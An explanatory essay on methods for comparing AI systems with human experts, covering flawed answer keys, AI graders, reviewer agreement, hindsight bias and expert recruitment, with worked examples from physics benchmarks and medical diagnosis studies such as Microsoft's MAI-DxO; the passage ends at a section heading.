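Even good answer keys contain mistakes, and disagreements between the key and a strong program can help find them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, contributed by experts along with solutions. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each time, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

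If nobody had checked the answer key, the experts' mistakes would have counted against the AI. Using a key written by experts also implies that those experts would score 100%, but these experts had made mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* did not have a separate group of people solve the problems, so it provides no measured human score.

The check would not have flagged a wrong solution that matched Astra's answer, and some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chandra and colleagues also discovered afterwards that two problems did not fully specify their conventions. They changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had used, but a physicist who made another reasonable choice could still lose the point.

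In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics tests. They attributed 194 to the questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the models. In one question, for example, the expected energy depended on which of two conventions the solver used, and the two results differed by a factor of four.

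On four of the six tests, however, the physicists reviewed only questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. One of these was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where they removed 86 of 202 questions and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The removals are enough to explain that rise, since 47.3% of 202 is about 96, and 96 of the remaining 116 is 83%. Removing these faulty questions was reasonable, but faulty questions that the model happened to get "right" stayed in, and the physicists didn't review other models' failures on the remaining questions. If the comparison had been with people, this procedure would have favored the AI.

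The evidence from CritPt, another of the six tests, is stronger. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions, so physicists derived their own for 56 of the problems. The model scored 82.6% against those solutions, before anyone had changed a question. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, its score would have been 66%, so the choice of problems can't explain the difference.

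A fair review covers every answer marked wrong on both sides. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the reference marks 140 of the AI's answers wrong, and 95 of those are actually right. It marks 60 of the physicians' answers wrong, and 20 of those are right. Assume that the reviewers always find the truth:

| What the reviewers do | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 94% |
| Regrade only the AI's answers | 95.5% | 94% |
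| Regrade only the physicians' answers | 86% | 96% |
| Review both sides, correct the key and rescore everyone | About 95% | About 88% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from rescoring. The physicians had received credit for 80 wrong answers that matched the original key, and they lose nearly all of that credit only when the researchers apply the corrected key to every answer.

Reviewers should see the answer key's answer and the disputed answer in random order, without knowing which is which or who gave them. Otherwise they may defend the key, or defer to an AI with a good reputation. Blinding matters more for judging an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray than for physics, where anyone can check a derivation. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because nobody will dispute an error in the key that the experts and the AI both repeat.

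### Cases without a certain answer

Sometimes no available evidence settles the diagnosis. Suppose a panel thinks that each of 100 patients has a 70% chance of pneumonia. If researchers label all 100 as having pneumonia, a reader who always says "pneumonia" scores 100%. But if the panel's probabilities are right, about 30 of the patients don't have it, and the reader's true accuracy is about 70%. Researchers can avoid inflating the score by giving 0.7 points for "pneumonia" and 0.3 for "no pneumonia". They can also check the panel's probabilities on patients who later had a definitive test, since about 70% of those given a 70% chance should turn out to have the disease.

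Excluding uncertain cases is simpler, but it removes many of the hardest ones and changes the case mix. A study that excludes them should at least report the result with and without them.

Another approach, called latent class analysis, treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the accuracy of several tests from how often they agree. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* applied it to 623 samples from patients tested for campylobacter, a gut infection. The traditional reference, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, missed some infections, so some correct positive results from the newer tests counted as false alarms. This made every newer test look less accurate than it was. The analysis estimated the sensitivity of two of the newer tests at 98.5% and 97.2%.

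This method needs assumptions about which tests share errors, because the data may not be enough to estimate everything. The colorectal cancer example in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* assumes that the reference's errors are independent of the test's. That assumption would be risky for a panel of doctors judging other doctors.

### Current guidance

STARD-AI, the current reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network. It adapts the older STARD guideline because, as *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* noted, researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic AI without AI-specific guidance. The general checklist, *The STARD reporting checklist* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2025), already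 covers the reference standard's cut-offs, what its assessors knew about the other test results, and how researchers handled unclear results. Following a reporting guideline lets readers see these choices but doesn't ensure that they are sound.

The QUADAS tools are for judging bias. The latest general version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. Its users first describe the ideal study for their question, which is also useful when designing a comparison. QUADAS-C extends the previous version rather than QUADAS-3, but its questions suit comparisons between doctors and AI particularly well. They cover whether both were measured against the same reference standard, whether each judged the cases without knowing the other's results, and whether the conditions gave either an advantage.

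Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are based mainly on expert consensus and theory, with limited evidence of how much bias each one prevents. The checklist also has no separate question about mistakes that the panel and the readers share. A panel that excludes the readers and never sees their answers could pass the incorporation question and still repeat most of the readers' errors.

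### Checking an AI grader

Someone also has to decide whether an answer matches the key. This is easy for yes-or-no answers and harder for free text, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should both count. Simple rules can mark correct answers wrong. In one of the physics tests that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed the same quantity as √6P/18. Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting their questions to have numerical answers.

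Many studies now use a language model as the grader. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a proposal mostly by Google employees, that such graders tend to favor long answers and their own output. They recommend choosing a grader from a different model family than the system under test, giving it written scoring rules, and checking it against answers that experts have graded.

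For that check, researchers draw a random sample of answers from each side, and at least two experts grade them independently without seeing the AI's verdicts. They then count two kinds of mistake separately for each side: correct answers that the grader rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. A single overall figure isn't enough. Suppose the AI system and the physicians both get 70% of cases right, and the grader behaves like this:

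| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2% | 10% | 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 71.6% |
| Physicians | 10% | 4% | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 64.2% |

With equal numbers of answers from each side, the grader agrees with the experts on about 94% of them, which sounds excellent. Yet it creates a lead of more than seven points out of nothing. Researchers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation:

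true score = (grader's score − wrong answers accepted) / (1 − correct answers rejected − wrong answers accepted).

For the physicians, this gives (0.642 − 0.04) / 0.86 = 70%. But the correction is imprecise if the error rates come from a small sample. For example, if the 10% comes from ten rejections among 100 correct answers, its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%, and the physicians' corrected score could be anywhere from 66% to 77%.

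Checking only the answers that a grader rejected can't show how many wrong answers it accepted. Ansari and colleagues limited their checks in this way on four of their tests.

The experts' grades need scrutiny too. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more, so an AI grader's agreement with one physician means little unless we know how often a second physician would agree. Published studies often leave out information that readers need to judge how reliable the grades are. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined papers in which language researchers used people to evaluate long AI-written texts, and found that only around half included guidelines for the graders or justified the qualities being rated.

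Graders, whether human or AI, should not know who gave an answer. Many verdicts are borderline, such as whether "pneumonia" is close enough to "bacterial pneumonia", and a grader who expects one side to be better may judge its borderline answers more leniently. Removing names may not be enough, because a program might write three paragraphs where a physician writes three words. Both sides should therefore enter their diagnoses in the same short form. Researchers can test whether style still affects grading by submitting the same diagnosis twice, once in each side's usual wording, and checking whether the grader reaches the same verdict.

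## Measuring how far expert reviewers disagree

Experts often disagree when they review a chart or grade an answer, so researchers have to combine their verdicts into one. The method they choose can double or triple the error rate they find in the same charts.

### Two reviewers and 1,000 charts

Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 1,000 patient charts and flag the ones in which they think a doctor made a diagnostic error. Each flags 100 charts, 50 of which the other also flags.

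| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A doesn't flag | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The doctors' error rate is 5% if both reviewers must flag a chart, 10% if the researchers use only one reviewer, and 15% if a flag from either is enough. A program with a comparable error rate of 8% would do worse than the doctors if both reviewers must agree and better otherwise.

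The reviewers agree on 50 + 850 = 900 charts, or 90%, but most of these are charts that neither flagged. If each had picked 100 charts at random, both would have flagged 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of charts and neither would have flagged 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 points they achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

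Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on the reviewers. Suppose each reviewer judges 90% of charts correctly, whether or not the chart contains an error, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time at any prevalence. But their kappa changes a great deal:

| Charts with an error | Charts each reviewer flags | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
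|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 82% | 80.7% | 0.07 |

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, and two reviewers' false alarms seldom fall on the same chart, so kappa is low. That is good reason to distrust the flags, but it doesn't mean that these reviewers are worse than reviewers elsewhere with a higher kappa. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of verdicts alongside kappa.

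A kappa can also measure agreement on a different question from the one a reader has in mind. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, who studied English general practice, report a kappa of 0.63 and call their agreement higher than in most comparable studies. But their reviewers sorted consultations into three groups: no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, and a missed diagnostic opportunity. One reviewer flagged a missed opportunity in 136 of 2,064 consultations and the other in 106, but only 35 consultations were flagged by both. On whether there was a missed opportunity, they agreed in 91.7% of consultations, against 89.0% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.25. The 0.63 mostly reflects agreement about whether the doctor had made a new diagnosis.

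### How reviewers settle their disagreements

Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, studied 146 patients who saw a doctor at a Japanese hospital's outpatient department and had an unplanned admission within 14 days. Before the visit, all had answered questions from an AI system, which gave the doctor a list of ten possible diagnoses.

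Two reviewers independently scored each case from 1 to 7 for how strongly they believed a diagnostic error had occurred. The researchers confirmed an error if both scores were 5 or higher and ruled it out if both were 3 or lower. They confirmed errors in 9 cases, ruled them out in 123 and left 14 undecided. A third reviewer's scores confirmed 6 more errors and ruled out 5. The three reviewers then discussed the last 3 cases and confirmed 1, for a total of 16 errors.

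The error rate is therefore 9/146 = 6.2% if it includes only the errors that the original two reviewers confirmed, and 16/146 = 11.0% after adjudication. Adding all 14 undecided cases to the original nine gives 23/146 = 15.8%.

The 15.8% is only an upper limit on the rate for a rule under which either reviewer's flag is enough, because a score of 4 also left a case undecided. If one reviewer gave a 4 and the other a 2, neither had flagged an error. The scoring rules also imply a lower limit. The third reviewer could confirm an error only if exactly one of the original two had given a 5 or higher. The third reviewer confirmed an error in six cases, which brings the number flagged by at least one original reviewer to 15 or more. The rate is therefore between 10.3% and 15.8%.

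This uncertainty affects what the study can show about AI. Kawamura and colleagues compare their 11.0% error rate with rates of 13.7% and 20.9% in earlier studies of similar patients, and suggest that the AI system may have reduced errors. A more lenient rule for counting errors might have brought their rate up to 13.7%. The study also had no comparison group of patients who didn't use the system.

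| | Both reviewers must flag | After adjudication | Either reviewer's flag is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| English general practice | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Japanese outpatients | 6.2% | 11.0% | 10.3% to 15.8% |

In both studies, reviewers identified more errors through adjudication than they had agreed on independently, as they did in the study of medical inpatients, where the count rose from 18 to 50. The higher count can be an improvement, because one reviewer may point out a test result that the other overlooked. But a reviewer may also give in to a more confident colleague, and one person's opinion is then counted as two. The English researchers reduced this risk by letting reviewers continue to disagree, and they still disagreed about 16 consultations. Discussion couldn't reveal errors that both reviewers had missed, because they discussed only the consultations that at least one of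 them had flagged.

Reviewers don't necessarily agree more as they work together longer. Between the first and second halves of the English reviews, overall agreement rose from 76% to 83%, but agreement on missed opportunities fell from 20% to 13% of the consultations that either reviewer flagged. The numbers were small, so the fall may be due to chance. A better test of adjudication is whether a second pair of reviewers reaches the same verdicts on the same charts.

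### Whether a death was preventable

In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of how well doctors agree on whether better care would have prevented a death. Doctors completed 383 reviews of the records of 111 patients who had died in seven US veterans' hospitals, with some records reviewed several times. The sample excluded patients admitted for comfort care and deliberately included many deaths in which a preventable problem was likely.

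Hofer and others reanalyzed the reviews in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016). Reviewers had called the death probably or definitely preventable in 33 of the 383 reviews (8.6%) and were uncertain in another 65. The reliability of a single review was 0.23, meaning that only 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from inconsistent judgements. Reliability was similar, at 0.27, in a British set of 191 deaths.

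Averaging several reviews of the same death makes the result more reliable. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single review has a reliability of r = 0.25, averaging three reviews raises it to 0.50. Reaching 0.80, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about an individual death, takes 12 reviews. Yet most estimates of preventable deaths in US hospitals rely on one to three reviewers, according to Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007).

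Unreliable reviews also inflate the count of preventable deaths when such deaths are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer finds 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The reviewer reports about 58 preventable deaths, almost six times the true number. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove differences between reviewers and random variation, fewer than 1% of deaths counted as probably or definitely preventable.

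Hayward and Hofer had also estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months with the best care. A critique in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), called this irrelevant to safety, because the purpose of studying an accident is to prevent the next one, however long the patient might have lived. That is a good reason to investigate such deaths, but it doesn't make the reviewers' verdicts more reliable. The corrected figure isn't a true count of preventable deaths either, because the correction removes random disagreement but not mistakes that most reviewers make. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that reviewers' estimates match the real probability that a patient could have survived.

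Reviewers may agree more about what happened than about what could have happened instead. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who died in hospital, reviewers agreed well on whether care had harmed a patient but only fairly well on whether the harm was preventable.

### Hindsight bias

Reviewers usually know how a case ended, which makes an error look more obvious than it was at the time. Zwaan and Singh explain that this hindsight bias leads reviewers to overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was when the doctor saw the patient.

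Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, bias, had 191 Dutch doctors judge the care in four written cases. Each doctor learned at random that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The care was otherwise identical. These are the shares of doctors who rated it adequate in the three cases where the outcome made a difference:

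| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who were told of the bad outcome thought it had been 32% likely, compared with 15% among those who were not told the outcome.

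van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors. In one of their cases, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lungs. The patient either recovers or turns out to have a clot, but the trainee's oversight is the same. Across six such cases, supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the bad outcome turned a pass into a fail.

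A second reviewer offers little protection against outcome bias if both reviewers know the outcome. In the abdominal pain case, 16% of doctors considered the care inadequate when they weren't told the outcome, and 56% did when told it was bad. Two doctors chosen at random would both call the care inadequate 0.16² ≈ 3% of the time without the outcome and 0.56² ≈ 31% of the time with it. Requiring both to agree makes findings of inadequate care less common but doesn't remove the bias they share.

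Error rates from chart reviews may therefore be too high, which would make any program compared with them look better than it is. In the Japanese study, every patient had been hospitalized unexpectedly, and the two original reviewers also confirmed the final diagnoses from the discharge summaries.

The remedy is to show reviewers only what the doctor could have known and to include cases that ended well. A PSNet commentary discusses a missed aortic dissection in which a small calcium deposit on the chest X-ray was supposedly a clue, though the original case presentation had to magnify the deposit to make it visible. The commentary argues that missing the diagnosis was an error only if trained observers who didn't know the outcome would have seen the deposit and diagnosed the dissection. A human baseline tests this, because the readers answer without knowing the diagnosis.

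### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Experts can disagree about what they see even when they aren't judging a colleague's conduct. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each pathologist read slides from 60 of 240 biopsies, one slide per biopsy. Three leading specialists had already read all 240 slides independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

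The diagnoses fell into four categories: benign; atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts; and invasive cancer.

| Reference diagnosis | Biopsies | Pathologists agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious | Panel members' own first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
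| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| All | 240 | 75.3% | 10% | 15% | 90.3% |

The overall agreement rate of 75.3% depends on the case mix. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice, so everyday agreement is probably higher. The pathologists also couldn't ask for more slides or a second opinion, which they could do at work.

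Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia.

Because the panel members had helped to write the reference diagnoses, their agreement with each other is a more independent measure than the 90.3% that seems to put them well ahead of the other pathologists. All three gave the same initial diagnosis for 180 biopsies. For each of the other 60, at most one of the three possible pairs could agree. Average agreement between two panel members was therefore between 180/240 = 75% and (180 + 60/3)/240 = 83%.

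### Leaving each expert out of the panel

When the same experts provide both the human baseline and the reference standard, each expert needs a reference that excludes their own vote. Leave-one-out scoring does this in three steps:

1. Set aside one expert and combine the other experts' answers into a reference.
2. Score both the expert and the AI against that reference.
3. Repeat for every expert and average the results for each side.

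The AI has to face the same reduced panels as the experts. Take the earlier example of a three-expert panel and an equally accurate AI, each right on 85% of cases with independent mistakes. If a coin toss decides the reference whenever the two remaining experts disagree, the scores are:

| Scoring method | Expert | AI | Apparent AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against all three experts | 87.2% | 80.7% | −6.5 points |
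| Expert against the other two, AI against all three | 74.5% | 80.7% | +6.2 points |
| Both against the same two experts | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0 |

Scoring the expert against two colleagues but the AI against all three experts gives the AI a more accurate reference and raises its score by six points, even though it is no more accurate than the expert. The two tie again when scored against the same reference. The 74.5% score is well below the true 85% because two experts and a coin toss make a poor reference, so a larger panel would be better.

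Researchers need to record each expert's answers before any discussion, because they can't remove one person's influence from a joint verdict afterwards. Leave-one-out scoring also can't correct for mistakes that the experts share, which is a problem with any imperfect reference standard.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

If experts agree with each other on only 75% of cases, it may seem that no program could meaningfully be more than 75% accurate. But agreement and accuracy measure different things. In the example above, two experts agree on 74.5% of cases, although each is right on 85%. A program that was right on 95%, with independent mistakes, would agree with either expert on

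0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%

of cases. A program can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

Disagreement limits how accurate the experts can be. When two experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong. If they agree on 90% of cases, their average accuracy can be at most 95%. It could be far lower, because they may both be wrong on many of the cases where they agree. Neither their disagreement nor their shared errors limit how accurate the program can be.

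El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *HUME*, likewise argue against treating human performance as an upper bound. They compared people with 13 language-processing models, and the best models often outscored the people. But they warn that where people disagree widely, a model's "superhuman" score may come from reproducing patterns in the labels rather than from better understanding.

### Mistakes and unsettled questions

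One task in *HUME* was to group scientific papers by topic. Two people's groupings agreed no better than chance, and the human score was 49 out of 100. On a similar task about cities, agreement was close to perfect and the human score was 98. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that the paper-grouping task was ambiguous, not that people were bad at it. That is plausible, but low agreement alone can't establish it, since people who didn't know the subject would also disagree.

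When experts explain their answers to each other, they can often find out whether they disagree because someone made a mistake or because they draw the line between categories in different places. In the breast biopsy study, two of the three panel members initially missed a tiny area of invasive cancer in one slide, which the panel confirmed when it met. A majority vote would have made their mistake the official answer. If experts see the same features and still disagree, they probably draw the line differently. Such disagreements are likely with atypia because, as Elmore and colleagues note, breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and pathologists impose the boundaries.

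Having experts reread cases without seeing their earlier answers gives further evidence about why they disagree. An expert who changes their answer may have been careless or may find the case borderline. Experts who repeat their own answers but differ from each other are more likely to be using different definitions, and written criteria might reduce their disagreement. Elmore and colleagues deliberately gave their pathologists no standard definitions, so the disagreement they measured includes differences in definition.

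Evidence from outside the panel can settle some of these disputes, but it is often missing. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do. For 17 biopsies, the panel had initially disagreed and its final diagnosis differed from the other pathologists' most common one. When the researchers used the most common diagnosis for these biopsies instead, overall agreement changed little. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few of the panel's decisions, but it doesn't show which diagnoses were right.

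When a disagreement comes from a mistake, researchers should correct the reference and count the mistake against whoever made it. When the question has no settled answer, they can report the distribution of the experts' answers, or replace the question with one that later events can answer, such as whether the patient developed invasive cancer within ten years. If a program matches a panel's "atypia" labels more often than other pathologists do, it has learned that panel's threshold for atypia. Researchers could tell whether that threshold is better only by following the patients' later health.

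## Recruiting the experts and setting their working conditions

Researchers decide which experts take the test, what they may look up, how long they have and whom they may ask. Each of these choices can raise or lower the human score even if the experts' skill stays the same. The right choices depend on the claim the researchers want to make, and they need to settle them before anyone starts the test.

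### Equal conditions and usual conditions

Under equal conditions, the people and the AI system get the same information, tools and time, so the study compares their abilities. Under usual conditions, each side works as it would in practice, so the study compares two ways of doing the work. In the pneumonia example, equal conditions would give the physicians only the X-ray and the admission note. Usual conditions would also let them examine the patient, order tests and call a radiologist.

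Suppose a study tries several arrangements on 1,000 patients with a cough and gets these invented results:

| Who decides | What they have | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program | X-ray and admission note | 88% |
| Physicians | X-ray and admission note | 84% |
| Physicians | The same, plus the patient, further tests and a radiologist | 92% |
| Physicians using the program | Everything above | 93% |

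The program is four points better than physicians at interpreting the two documents. But a hospital would lose four points of accuracy if it replaced its physicians with the program, and would gain one point if it gave them the program to use. "AI beats doctors" describes only the first result, and a hospital deciding what to buy also needs the other two.

Equal conditions are hard to arrange because the same rule can affect the AI and the experts differently. A language model always works by exchanging text, but physicians rarely diagnose patients by typing questions into a chat window. A ban on reference books doesn't affect a program that wouldn't have used them, but it changes how a physician works. Researchers can measure a restriction's effect by testing physicians with and without it.

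Under usual conditions, though, physicians who can examine the patient may beat a program that sees only the file, and the result won't show whether they reasoned better or had more information. A study with the resources for both arrangements should run both, with different physicians in each so that nobody sees a case twice.

### Specialty and experience

The readers should have the same specialty as the people who now do the work named in the claim. This is harder when the test covers many specialties, because heart specialists would do badly on skin diseases, and generalists would normally refer many of the hardest cases to someone else. Researchers can send each case to a matching specialist or let a generalist choose which specialist to consult. The second option is closer to practice and also tests whether the generalist recognizes the kind of problem, but it measures a team, so the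 claim should be about AI compared with a team.

Years in practice are an easy measure of experience, but an average can obscure large differences within a group. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested an AI agent called MIRA against two groups of physicians, all working under the same conditions as the agent. The first group was four specialists from one German university hospital, with between 7 and 11 years of practice. The second had four residents with 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 5 years, a radiologist with 12 and a blood and cancer specialist with 15. The second group's average is 5.8 years, but half its members had 1.5 years or less. Because the study kept the groups separate, readers can see whether the agent outperforms established specialists or only a mixed group that includes beginners.

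Experience on the particular task matters too. A physician who has worked in a clinic for 20 years may not have read a chest X-ray unaided for most of that time. Researchers can ask each reader how many cases of the kind being tested they handled in the past year, and publish the answers with the scores.

### Recruitment and pay

Volunteers may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, have more free time, or know the researchers. Inviting physicians at random from a professional register gives a more representative sample, but only if a fair number accept, so researchers should report how many they invited and how many refused.

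Studies can use a screening test to exclude people who aren't really experts, provided that its cases are separate from those used for the baseline. If researchers test 40 physicians, keep the ten best and report those ten scores, the baseline will be too high, because some of the ten were lucky on those cases. Dropping the slowest or least accurate participants afterwards creates the same bias, and dropping the most accurate ones would make the AI look better by comparison.

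How experts are paid affects how carefully they work. At $15 a case, a physician who spends five minutes on each earns $180 an hour, and one who spends 15 minutes earns $60. An hourly rate removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward accuracy. Researchers can add a bonus for accuracy, which should follow the study's scoring rule. If vague answers score nothing, physicians need to know, because one who would write "probably a lymphoma, refer" at work might risk a more exact guess on a test.

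### Practice, time and help

A program's developers have usually tried it on similar cases and adjusted its instructions before the test begins. Readers should likewise get a few unscored practice cases with feedback, so that they aren't still learning the software during the test. Researchers can check for this by giving each reader the cases in a different random order and comparing scores on the first and last cases each reader answered. A rising score suggests that readers were still learning the software, and a falling score suggests that they were getting tired.

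Experts may rush even without a time limit, as a tired physician with 20 cases left might. Recording the time spent on each case takes little effort. If slower answers are no more accurate than fast ones on cases of similar difficulty, lack of time is a less likely explanation for a low score.

If the test uses published cases, an expert who searches for an unusual combination of symptoms may find the case and its answer. Barring all reference materials prevents this but also removes a normal part of the job. It is better to use unpublished cases, or to provide a fixed library that doesn't contain the test cases and log what each expert opens.

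If physicians would normally discuss a hard case with colleagues, testing them alone understates what a hospital can do. AI help is harder to control than help from colleagues, because a search engine may now show an AI-written answer above its results. Secret use of AI would probably raise the human score, so it could hide an AI's lead but is unlikely to create a false one.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

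*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint behind Microsoft's announcement that its system was four times as accurate as physicians. The researchers turned 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. Each exercise opens with a two- or three-sentence summary of the patient, such as a 52-year-old man with fever and breathing trouble. The person or program doing the exercise then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis.

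The human readers were 21 physicians practicing in the US or UK, 17 in primary care and four as hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. They used a chat interface, saw the cases in random order and never learned whether their answers were right. They had no limit on time or on the number of tests they could order.

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept hidden while building the system. On average, each completed 36 cases and got 19.9% right, and the best physician got 41%. Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play five doctors on an imaginary panel, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests.

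| | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a newer OpenAI model, alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, a low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI's lead over lone physicians owes little to its imaginary panel, because o3 scored 78.6% without one. The AI also didn't win just by ordering more tests. The most accurate version spent 2.4 times as much as the physicians, but the low-cost version spent less than they did and still got four times as many cases right.

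The physicians in the study are harder to defend as a baseline for "doctors". Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases cover so many specialties, but they acknowledge that generalists might refer the more complex ones. They give the example of an undiagnosed cancer, where a primary care physician forms initial hypotheses and sends the patient to a cancer specialist, who arranges the advanced tests. In the study, the primary care physician had to do both jobs. Answers were also scored as incorrect if they named the right general category of disease but got its cause or site badly wrong, although such an answer might have been enough for a good referral.

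Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. In a sense, teams have already solved these cases, because the doctors who treated the patients, or the experts who discussed the published cases, reached the diagnoses that count as correct. That doesn't make a team's true accuracy 100%, since a journal is unlikely to publish a case that nobody solved. But it does show that the 20% scored by generalists working alone understates what doctors can achieve on these cases.

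### Why the physicians worked closed-book

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the original cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and because some search engines show AI-generated summaries that might have given hints. They wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities" without help from AI.

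Both reasons are sound, and the AI systems had no search tool either, so the rule suits a comparison of unaided ability. But it excluded textbooks and clinical guidelines along with the journal's answers. Nori and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that real physicians can consult textbooks, colleagues, the guidelines in electronic records and even language models. They call their measurement of physicians a "first-order approximation".

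Other conditions may also have lowered the human score. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues had asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. At 36 cases each, they spent about seven hours on difficult diagnoses. The preprint doesn't report what the physicians earned or whether they had any practice cases. Practice could have helped because the simulated patient refused vague requests, so a physician had to order a "CBC" (a complete blood count) rather than "blood work".

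The AI could send several questions or tests at once, while physicians sent them one at a time, but this difference in the interface did not affect the AI's accuracy. When Nori and colleagues made MAI-DxO work one step at a time on the 56 cases, its accuracy was still 83.9%, and its tests cost less ($3,991 per case, down from $5,084). This kind of comparison is a good way to handle an unequal condition that researchers can't easily remove, because it measures how much the difference matters.

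The same check gives a fairer comparison of the scores. The AI figures in the table cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' figure covers only the 56 recent ones. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases, even though most of them appeared after the models' training ended and the models may have seen the older cases in training. On the 56 cases, MAI-DxO led the physicians by 83.9 − 19.9 = 64 points, slightly more than its lead in the table.

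### The simulated patient and the AI grader

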